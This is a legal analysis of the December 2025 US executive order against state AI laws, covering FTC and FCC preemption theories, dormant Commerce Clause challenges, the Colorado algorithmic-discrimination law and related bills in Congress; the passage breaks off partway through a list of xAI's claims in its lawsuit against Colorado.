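# The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws and the disputes over its legality

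## What the order directs and the main views of its legality

Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directs US federal agencies to act against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The Federal Register published the official text as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. Other agencies are to look for ways to withhold federal money from states with such laws, or to argue that federal law already overrides those laws. The magazine Governing counted 159 AI laws passed by 46 states in 2025. Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws when Trump signed the order, and it still had not by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends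 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal executive branch officials. It can set policy for them and assign them work, but it "cannot require or forbid states to do anything", as Pfefferkorn (2025), a Stanford researcher, put it. By contrast, a statute passed by Congress can bind states, companies and citizens.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. A federal statute can also preempt state law without saying so. In conflict preemption, a court sets aside a state law because nobody can obey both it and a federal law, or because it obstructs the federal law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary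 for the Institute for Law & AI, noted that an agency's regulations can preempt too, but generally only where Congress gave the agency power to make them. All of these forms of preemption depend on Congress. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a January 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, calls congressional action or authorization the "critical predicate".

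A company that owed a duty under a state AI law on 10 December 2025 still owed it on 12 December. The company also could not use the order as a defence, because under section 9(c) the order creates no right that a party could enforce in court.

### From the moratorium to the signed text

Congress had considered restricting state AI laws by statute. In 2025 the House version of the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained what Hung (2026) describes as a decade-long moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Under the Senate's version, states that drew on a federal broadband program would have had to stop enforcing most AI-specific rules for ten years, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*. By the final drafts, according to Bullock, only states that chose to take a share of $500 million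 in new broadband money would have put their existing grants at risk. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that supporters then tried to revive the idea in the annual defense bill but gave up.

A draft of the executive order leaked to the press in November 2025. Reuters reported on 21 November that the White House had paused work on it, and three weeks later Trump signed a version that Bullock found "virtually identical" in substance. The changes were mostly to the draft's criticisms. The draft had criticized two state laws by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to write and publish safety protocols. It had also dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. The signed order still criticizes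 Colorado's law but doesn't mention SB 53 or catastrophic risk. Bullock considered this a small concession to people worried about AI safety, and thought it lowered the odds of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

The White House also added child safety, which the draft had not mentioned, and gave David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, a consulting role in every agency's review of its grants.

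### What sections 3 to 8 require

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department created it on 9 January 2026, a day early. The task force is to challenge laws inconsistent with the aim in section 2, "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework", but it needs a legal ground to do so in court. The order names two grounds, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also covers any law "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". That judgment determines whether the department sues, but a court decides whether the state law is unlawful.

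Under section 4, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws that identifies onerous laws and those the task force should look at. The order does not define "onerous" beyond conflict with the policy in section 2. The list must at least include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Travis Hall of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, who had spent more than six years at the Commerce bureau that handles digital policy, told IAPP to expect "political considerations" to drive the selection.

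Section 5 concerns federal grants to states. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, or BEAD, is a $42.45 billion grant program that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. Bullock cites an estimate that more than $21 billion of this is non-deployment funds, which states do not need for building networks. Commerce also had until 11 March to issue a notice making states with laws on its list ineligible for those funds. Section 5(b) directs every federal agency, with no deadline, to review its discretionary grants, meaning those it has some choice in awarding, and determine whether it may require states not to enact conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs.

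Section 6 concerns the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator. Its chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's 90 days run from the publication of the Commerce list, which was late and so held up the FCC as well. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, found on 22 June that Commerce had published neither its list nor its BEAD notice, and that Justice was the only department to have met its deadline.

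Section 7 separately directed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement by 11 March. A policy statement publishes an agency's view of the law but does not bind the public as a rule or statute does. This one had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC missed the deadline and released a proposed statement for comment on 1 July.

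Section 8 directs Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026. It has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

Section 8 also contains the order's only exceptions. The recommendation to Congress may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. At the signing, Sacks spoke as if the child-safety exception applied to the whole order, saying "we're not pushing back on that" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). Pfefferkorn similarly read the text as an apparent signal to leave states alone when they crack down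 on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Bullock's narrower reading, that the exception limits only what the White House may propose to Congress, fits the text better. Nothing in sections 3 or 5 stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Sacks's assurance is a political promise, and it would be hard to apply because states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as protections for children.

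Existing law limits everything the order directs. Officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and Commerce may cut off broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order therefore gives no agency a new power. It is also awkward to challenge in court, because an official who exceeds the law also exceeds the order. As a result, the legal disputes are about individual agency actions as they occur.

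### The Colorado law

The order singles out one state law, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from 1 February 2026 developers of "high-risk" AI systems were to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer who followed the steps set out in the act, such as giving customers a statement about the system, would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the other side rebutted the presumption. The act also put duties on deployers, the businesses that use such systems. An employer, for example, had to notify people that it was using AI, let them correct wrong personal data and appeal adverse decisions, and report any discrimination it discovered to the state attorney general within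 90 days, according to HR Dive.

In section 1 of the order, Trump complains that Colorado's law could make developers build models that give false answers, so that no protected group experiences a "differential treatment or impact". The order takes that phrase from the statute's definition of algorithmic discrimination but omits the word "unlawful" before it. The Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which the use of AI results in "an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their age, race, disability or another listed trait.

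Bullock, who thinks the Colorado law is a bad one, based his answer on the word "unlawful." He argued that if only unlawful differences count, the act could require a false output only where some other valid law already did. This argument doesn't rule out a weaker version of Trump's complaint, that a developer unsure where a court would draw the line might adjust accurate results to be safe. But that complaint is about how firms would react to legal risk, and the act contains no instruction to falsify anything. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a narrower law based on notices to consumers, before courts had reached a final decision in the lawsuits against the original.

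### Three views of the order

The administration argues first that complying with many sets of rules at once is costly. A firm that offers one model nationwide has to follow the law of each state where it does business, and the order's purpose section describes this as a burden "particularly for start-ups", which have few lawyers. The draft added that companies end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet, concludes that the "most restrictive States should not be allowed to dictate national AI policy". The argument also rests on rivalry with China, which Trump said would "easily catch us" without a single federal standard.

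Some of the claims made in support of the order are imprecise. The fact sheet cites over 1,000 bills introduced in state legislatures, but companies have to obey only the ones that pass, which Sacks put at just over 100. At the signing, Trump spoke of "50 different approvals from 50 different states", but Colorado's act and SB 53 impose duties of care and disclosure and do not require approval before a model goes on sale. The underlying concern does not depend on those figures, because even a few states with large markets and differing rules can raise costs for a small firm.

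The order's defenders can point out that it commands only federal officials. The task force can defeat a state law only if a judge agrees that the law is invalid, and the legislative framework cannot take effect unless Congress enacts it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the signed version "legally more watertight" than the draft, Reason (2025) reported. Sacks described it as an interim measure that gives Trump "tools to push back on the most onerous and excessive state regulations" while the White House works with Congress. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes the order but told a roundtable that he was not concerned because it "doesn't apply against the states directly", according to Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025).

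Critics accept that the order cancels no state law, but they object that it uses threats to pursue what Congress refused to enact. *Trump goes to war with states over AI* (Northey and Clark, 2025) quotes Lyrissa Lidsky, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Florida, as saying, "It's usurping the legislative role". Lidsky pointed to the failed provisions in the budget and defense bills. Pat Parenteau, professor emeritus at Vermont Law and Graduate School, told the same reporters that the order is "long on rhetoric and short on legal authority" because no federal law "categorically preempts the states in this arena". Parenteau allowed that a state law might conflict with a specific federal statute, but courts would have to decide that case by case.

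Critics have described the order as both weak and coercive. The Center for Democracy and Technology called it "largely toothless", while the Brennan Center, in *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), accused Trump of trying to "strong-arm states into abandoning their AI laws". Both criticisms can be true if the pressure works before any court rules. A legislator weighing an AI bill has to consider a federal lawsuit and the loss of grants, and a state that wins in court three years later cannot recover the lost time. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York complained that the White House was "threatening to withhold hundreds of millions of dollars in broadband funding" from rural areas. Whether the threat deters legislators is an empirical question. Eight days after the signing, Axios found state lawmakers of both parties saying that they had no plans to stop passing AI laws.

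Critics often cite the Senate's 99–1 vote to strike the moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. The vote proves less than its margin suggests, because a struck provision is not law and removing it takes away no power that an agency already holds. Many opponents of the moratorium also objected to a ban on state laws without accompanying federal rules, which DeSantis called "an AI amnesty". The vote does show that no agency can claim Congress's approval for overriding state AI laws.

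Some people want one national standard but think the order is the wrong way to get it. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) that "we'd be much better off with a single federal solution", but that executive orders are "memos" and only legislation can change what states may do. He noted that Trump acknowledges this in the order by writing that his administration "must act with the Congress". Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, called Congress "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption" and observed that lawsuits can tackle only one law at a time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute partly shares this view. He welcomed the order as an attempt to "do what it can in the short term", but argued in his congressional testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, that the "Constitution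 assigns Congress the lead role in protecting interstate commerce".

Their best argument is that Congress can decide which subjects to take from the states and what federal rules to put in their place, which no lawsuit or grant condition could do. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in three areas (risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting) but leave alone general law, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. In November 2026 Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand as well.

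The legal disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether agencies such as the FTC and the FCC can displace state AI laws under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The second is whether the Justice Department can persuade judges that these laws violate the Constitution or conflict with existing federal law. The third is whether agencies can deny a state grants because of its AI laws when Congress created those grants for something else, such as broadband.

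## Whether federal agencies can override state AI laws without a new statute

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. It does not list presidential orders, so a president, or an agency acting on the president's instructions, must find authority in one of those three sources to displace a state law.

### The limits on a president acting alone

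The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Under a test from Justice Robert Jackson that courts still use, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and "at its lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. The majority also noted that Congress had considered and rejected a power of this kind in 1947. A judge could give similar weight to the Senate's 99–1 vote against the AI moratorium.

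*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) applied the same reasoning to an order aimed at a state. Texas police had not told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen later sentenced to death, of his right to contact the Mexican consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review such cases, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with it, holding that the treaties did not bind state courts without legislation from Congress and that a president could not make them binding by memorandum.

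A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it the power to do so. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC had ordered state regulators to use its accounting methods for telephone equipment when they set local phone rates. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the order, explaining that without a grant of power from Congress, "an agency literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" a state's valid legislation.

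Some executive orders have nevertheless displaced state law. One extended labor protections to federal employees, and in *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974) the Supreme Court let those protections override a Virginia libel judgment against a postal union. But a statute had authorized the president to regulate the conduct of executive branch employees. Executive Order 14365 cites no statute that gives the president authority over AI developers.

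The White House might get more help from *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies that they or their affiliates sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and heirs could make claims. The Clinton administration meanwhile agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a compensation fund. The Court struck down California's law 5–4 because it interfered with the president's foreign policy, even though no statute or treaty preempted it. Trump's supporters could argue that differing state AI laws similarly interfere with the president's policy toward China.

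The analogy to *Garamendi* is weak. That case depended on agreements with foreign governments, and in *Medellín* the Court confined this line of cases to the settlement of claims against foreign governments and nationals, a practice Congress had long accepted. The AI order is not based on any such agreement. If a general policy of outcompeting China were enough, a president could override almost any state regulation of business, and a court would probably want clearer authority before accepting that.

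The order relies on existing statutes to override state AI laws, mainly the FTC Act and any authority that communications law might provide. As Bullock observed, it does not claim that agencies can override those laws without authorization from Congress.

### The FTC's argument

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 1 July, applies section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the commission's long-standing test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it would affect the consumer's decisions.

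The FTC begins with advertising, arguing that AI companies have "explicitly and implicitly" told customers that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the evidence, including Anthropic's description of its Claude models as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cites a figure, from a Forbes column about Anthropic research, that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking on what an AI system tells them.

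The FTC infers from this that users reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise, so a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal misleads them. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model "surreptitiously" to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limitations, do not violate section 5 on this theory. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the FTC also accepts that AI systems legitimately balance accuracy with goals such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes ask for fiction.

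In the FTC's view, customers are no less deceived when a developer steers outputs because of pressure from a state law, and section 5 makes no exception for companies complying with state law. The FTC concludes that a state law that makes an AI company deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with section 5, which therefore preempts it.

Few lawyers would dispute that conclusion as worded, but it is hard to find a state law that requires deception. When it announced the statement, the FTC (2026) alleged only that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models. Altering an output need not be deceptive if the company tells its customers about it. The FTC added in a footnote that the narrower law Colorado passed in May 2026 "poses many of the same concerns" as the original.

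The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the statement for comment, and the comment period ran until 31 July. As Moriarty (2026) pointed out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the commission no longer had any members from the opposition party, so the unanimous vote is not evidence of bipartisan support. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer, had advised Lina Khan, the FTC's chair under President Joe Biden. The commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, though there was less news coverage of the statement after August.

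### A hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants on their likely performance. It discovers that its model marks down people with gaps in their work history, which lowers women's scores on average. The gaps help predict performance, so ignoring them makes the scores slightly less accurate. The company ignores them anyway, because Colorado's original law required reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. It continues to advertise the software as the most accurate way to find the best candidates.

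Under the FTC's theory, that advertisement now deceives employers. But the company could put a notice above every list of scores saying that the software ignores gaps in employment to reduce a disadvantage to women, which makes the scores somewhat less accurate. Employers would then know what they were buying. The company would still be complying with Colorado's law, which allowed such a notice and required developers to give customers documentation about their systems.

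Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, a company may avoid deception by making "truthful, non-misleading representations" about what its model is meant to do. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice must become more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what users expect. Even so, the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, treats such disclosure as a way to comply with both the FTC Act and Colorado's law.

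If a company can obey both state and federal law, one kind of conflict preemption is unavailable. The Supreme Court rejected a claim that obeying both was impossible in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A patient had sued a drug maker under state law for failing to warn of a drug's dangers, and the company argued that federal approval of the label prevented it from changing the warning. The Court found that the company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published its opinion that federal law preempted such suits, but the Court gave that opinion only as much weight as the agency's reasoning deserved.

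The FTC would then have to argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of section 5. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests the FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's make undisclosed distortion more likely by pressuring developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. In the hiring example, the company might have made hundreds of small adjustments during training and be unable to explain how they changed any one score. The applicants might also never see the notice shown to employers.

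This is a real practical problem, but it gives the FTC little reason to displace the state law. Under this argument, some companies will hide what they have done, but the FTC can already sue them for deception while leaving the state law in place. The Supreme Court did find an obstacle in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the plaintiffs claimed that a car should have had an airbag. The Transportation Department had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraint systems, and a ruling for the plaintiffs would have taken that choice away. Section 5 contains no comparable federal plan for how developers should balance accuracy against fairness.

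Obstacle preemption has also lost support among conservative judges. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the doctrine in *Wyeth*, and Moriarty notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

### Objections to the statement

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the nonprofits Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future in asking the FTC to withdraw the statement. Their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that a policy statement cannot preempt anything because it lacks the force of law. The groups cite a 2005 FCC policy statement on internet access. The FCC later tried to enforce that statement's principles against Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file-sharing traffic. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010, writing that "[p]olicy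 statements are just that—statements of policy".

The FTC's best reply is that section 5 itself preempts state law and the statement only explains how the commission reads that section. The reply is sound, and even the groups accept that obeying a state law is no defense to a violation of federal law and that the FTC may test its theory by suing a company. But it means the statement has little legal effect of its own. A developer that relied on the statement to ignore Colorado's law would still have to convince a judge that section 5 preempts that law. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means.

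More broadly, the groups object that Congress never authorized the FTC to set a national standard of accuracy for AI. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over matters of vast economic and political significance. Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct. The only case the FTC cites on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), involved a much more detailed statute, under which a federal agency closely controlled interstate gas pipelines.

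A defender of the FTC could answer that conflict preemption does not require a detailed statute. Section 5 is brief, but it would still override a state requirement that companies lie to their customers. That seems right, but it supports only a narrow theory, which a court would apply to one state requirement at a time. The FTC lost when it tried to go further in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990). A federal appeals court struck down a binding FTC rule against state restrictions on eye-care businesses because Congress had not clearly authorized the commission to override such laws.

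The groups also argue that the statement violates the First Amendment. They compare developers' choices of training data and model instructions to a newspaper's editorial decisions, and ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editing or carry a permanent disclaimer about their ideology. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to respond that it is regulating misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

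Moriarty, though critical of the statement, reads it similarly. On this reading, a company may give its chatbot any political slant if it doesn't claim to have none. But the FTC treats an ordinary promise of accuracy as an implied claim that the system has no slant. This makes almost every AI company responsible for the political content of its outputs unless it adds a disclaimer. The FTC offers little evidence that consumers understand the advertising this way. As the groups note, it cites no survey, and the 90% figure shows only that people rely on the answers they get.

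Bullock raised different objections before the FTC had written its statement. He could find no case in which the commission had used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. The FTC can fairly reply that laws like Colorado's are new. Bullock also noted that the commission published guidance under Khan suggesting that selling racially biased algorithms could be an unfair or deceptive practice. On that view, section 5 and Colorado's law have similar aims. A new commission may change its position, but courts give less weight to an agency's position when it has been inconsistent.

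Most directly, he argued that even an untruthful output need not deceive anyone if the company has given consumers enough information. The FTC has largely conceded this by allowing disclosure, and now argues only that adequate disclosure will be difficult in practice.

Some commenters agreed with parts of the statement. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) agreed that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives "materially different from the ones consumers reasonably expect", but thought that other parts of the statement departed significantly from the FTC's usual analysis.

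### The FCC's authority

The order's plan for an FCC disclosure standard is more ambitious because a valid FCC regulation, unlike the FTC's statement, would bind companies and could preempt state law directly. The FCC would first need authority from Congress to issue one. The standard's likely targets include two similar transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Bullock pointed out that the FCC's power under the Communications Act extends to telecommunications services, which do not include AI. A chatbot may reach its users over a network that the FCC regulates, but so does almost every other online business. According to Bullock, the FCC had never claimed significant authority over AI development, though its chairman, Brendan Carr, had said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act allowed it to preempt state AI laws.

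The FCC has some power over AI in telephone service. In 2024, it ruled that a law restricting robocalls with artificial voices covers AI-generated voices. The Communications Act also lets the FCC preempt state requirements that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. The agency might use that power against a state AI law that stopped a phone company from running its network. It is much harder to see how a law requiring AI developers to publish safety protocols would do that.

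People who disagree about preemption as a policy agree that the FCC's use of the Communications Act against state AI laws would not work. Lawrence Spiwak strongly supports preemption, but Bullock quotes him calling the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, one of the groups that oppose the FTC's statement, essentially agreed.

The Defense Production Act, which allows the government to gather information about industry, might offer slightly better support for a reporting rule. Under Biden, a Commerce Department bureau tried to use it to require reports from developers of advanced models. That attempt was controversial, and Bullock knew of no comparable power that the FCC could use.

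The FCC's 90 days for opening a proceeding had not begun by 22 June 2026 because the Commerce list was late. Opening a proceeding would not preempt any state law, because the order asks the FCC only to determine whether to adopt a standard.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could remove most of these difficulties by passing a statute that expressly preempts state AI laws. Section 8 of the order calls for such a statute, which Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF take as evidence that the order's drafters knew the FTC could not preempt those laws alone.

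The White House's March 2026 legislative framework proposes letting Americans seek redress when federal agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate the information those platforms provide. The three groups point out that this proposal is hard to reconcile with the FTC's plan to police the ideology of AI outputs.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, as also requiring twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill would impose federal duties on developers in exchange for a pause in state rules.

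House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, although Trahan is also a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Pressure for federal regulation was growing, but not everyone who wanted it supported preemption. On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to regulate the industry quickly while preserving the states' ability to oversee it. One signer, Keith Ellison of Minnesota, said that a federal law must not preempt state AI regulation and should let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules (Minnesota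 Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*).

Congress had still enacted no preemption bill by 29 November 2026, neither the June draft nor Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

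## Whether the Justice Department can defeat state AI laws in court

Without a new statute, the order's most direct tool against state AI laws is a Justice Department lawsuit.

### The task force and the right to sue

The Attorney General set up the AI Litigation Task Force in a 2026 memo to all Department of Justice employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The Attorney General or a designee chairs the group, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. Other members come from the department's senior offices, the Civil Division, and the office of the Solicitor General, who represents the government at the Supreme Court. The task force consults White House advisers about which laws to challenge. The memo repeats the order's grounds for suing almost word for word and names no state law as a target.

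Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a state law, so companies must keep obeying it until a judge issues an injunction or the state agrees not to enforce it. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, for example, applied for two months in 2026 while Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it with the department's support.

The United States can sue a state in federal court because a state's immunity from private lawsuits does not protect it from the federal government. But the Justice Department still needs a legal basis for asking a judge to block a law. Courts have long allowed it to seek an injunction when it argues that federal law preempts a state law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), for instance, the Supreme Court struck down three of the four parts of Arizona's immigration law that the Obama administration had challenged.

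The department's position is weaker when it alleges that a state is violating individuals' rights. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980) that the department could not sue over violations of citizens' Fourteenth Amendment rights without a statute authorizing the suit. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the department join an equal-protection case that someone else has started, if the Attorney General certifies that the case is "of general public importance". A separate statute lets the department file a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party.

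Bullock doubted that the task force would add much, because any company with a good claim against a costly state law could sue on its own. The task force might, however, win broader injunctions. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court told federal judges to issue injunctions no broader than the plaintiffs before them need. If xAI won, the injunction might therefore protect only xAI, but the United States could argue that it needs a law blocked for everyone.

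### The dormant Commerce Clause argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred that this power also limits the states, even where Congress has not acted. Under this doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws violate the doctrine.

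The argument is strongest against laws that regulate how developers build models. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and offers it in every state. If New York requires a change to the training, the developer cannot easily keep a separate version for New Yorkers, so people in Ohio get the changed model too. Ohioans, who cannot vote in New York, bear part of the cost. Several states could also make incompatible demands of the same model. According to Bullock, Andreessen Horowitz also argues that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to produce the safety benefits claimed for them.

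Supporters of this argument rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had told a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state, although the company already had a packing plant about 30 miles away in California. A new plant would have cost around $200,000, and Arizona stood to gain only a better reputation for its growers. The Supreme Court ruled for the company. Under the Court's test, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

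*Pike* is an awkward precedent for attacking a safety law because, as Bullock pointed out, the Court distinguished Arizona's rule from safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation. He also thought Andreessen Horowitz was asking judges to replace a legislature's policy judgment with their own. The burden may also be small. Bullock described California's SB 53 as requiring safety protocols that every developer of the most advanced models already writes and publishes.

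In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers. They argued that states may not control business conduct beyond their borders, and that the law failed the *Pike* test. They lost 5–4, and no justice accepted an almost automatic ban on laws with large effects in other states.

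The justices divided differently over *Pike*. Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges could not weigh the producers' costs against California's moral interest in the treatment of animals. The other six kept the balancing test. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan found that the producers had not shown a substantial burden, while John Roberts, Samuel Alito, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson would have let the claim continue.

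Bullock summarized *Ross* as holding that state laws generally survive unless they purposefully discriminate against outsiders. That is a fair account of Gorsuch's opinion, but it gives too little weight to the six votes for keeping the *Pike* balancing test. Barrett also agreed that the burden was substantial and wrote that she would have let the claim proceed if judges could have weighed that burden against the law's benefits. A challenger could therefore hope for five votes by showing that an AI law's benefits are measurable and small. This would be difficult with the RAISE Act, because experts disagree widely about the likelihood of the catastrophes it aims to prevent.

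A June 2025 ruling, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, gives challengers more help. Minnesota had prohibited drug makers from imposing excessive price increases on generic and off-patent drugs that reached consumers in the state. Manufacturers often sell to wholesalers elsewhere, so the law could control the price of a sale between two companies outside Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld an injunction against the law. It read *Ross* as leaving intact older cases that forbid a state to control sales wholly outside its borders.

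An AI company could argue that a rule on training similarly controls work done in another state. But California's pork law also determined how farmers in Iowa raised pigs, and the Supreme Court upheld it because it applied to pork sold in California. Most state AI laws resemble the pork law more than the drug law, because they set conditions for offering a product in the state and don't fix the price of a sale elsewhere. The Eighth Circuit's ruling also doesn't bind the courts that would hear challenges to the California, New York or Colorado laws.

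Bullock's prediction that the best-known state AI laws would survive therefore looks sound, though he allowed that the task force might defeat some other law. A law that exempted in-state developers from costly duties, for example, would probably be unconstitutional. He was equally doubtful about the order's other ground, preemption by existing federal regulations, because few of those deal with AI.

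### The Colorado case

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026 over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had by then postponed the law's start from February to 30 June. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes four constitutional claims. xAI argued that the law:

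- violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what Grok expresses;
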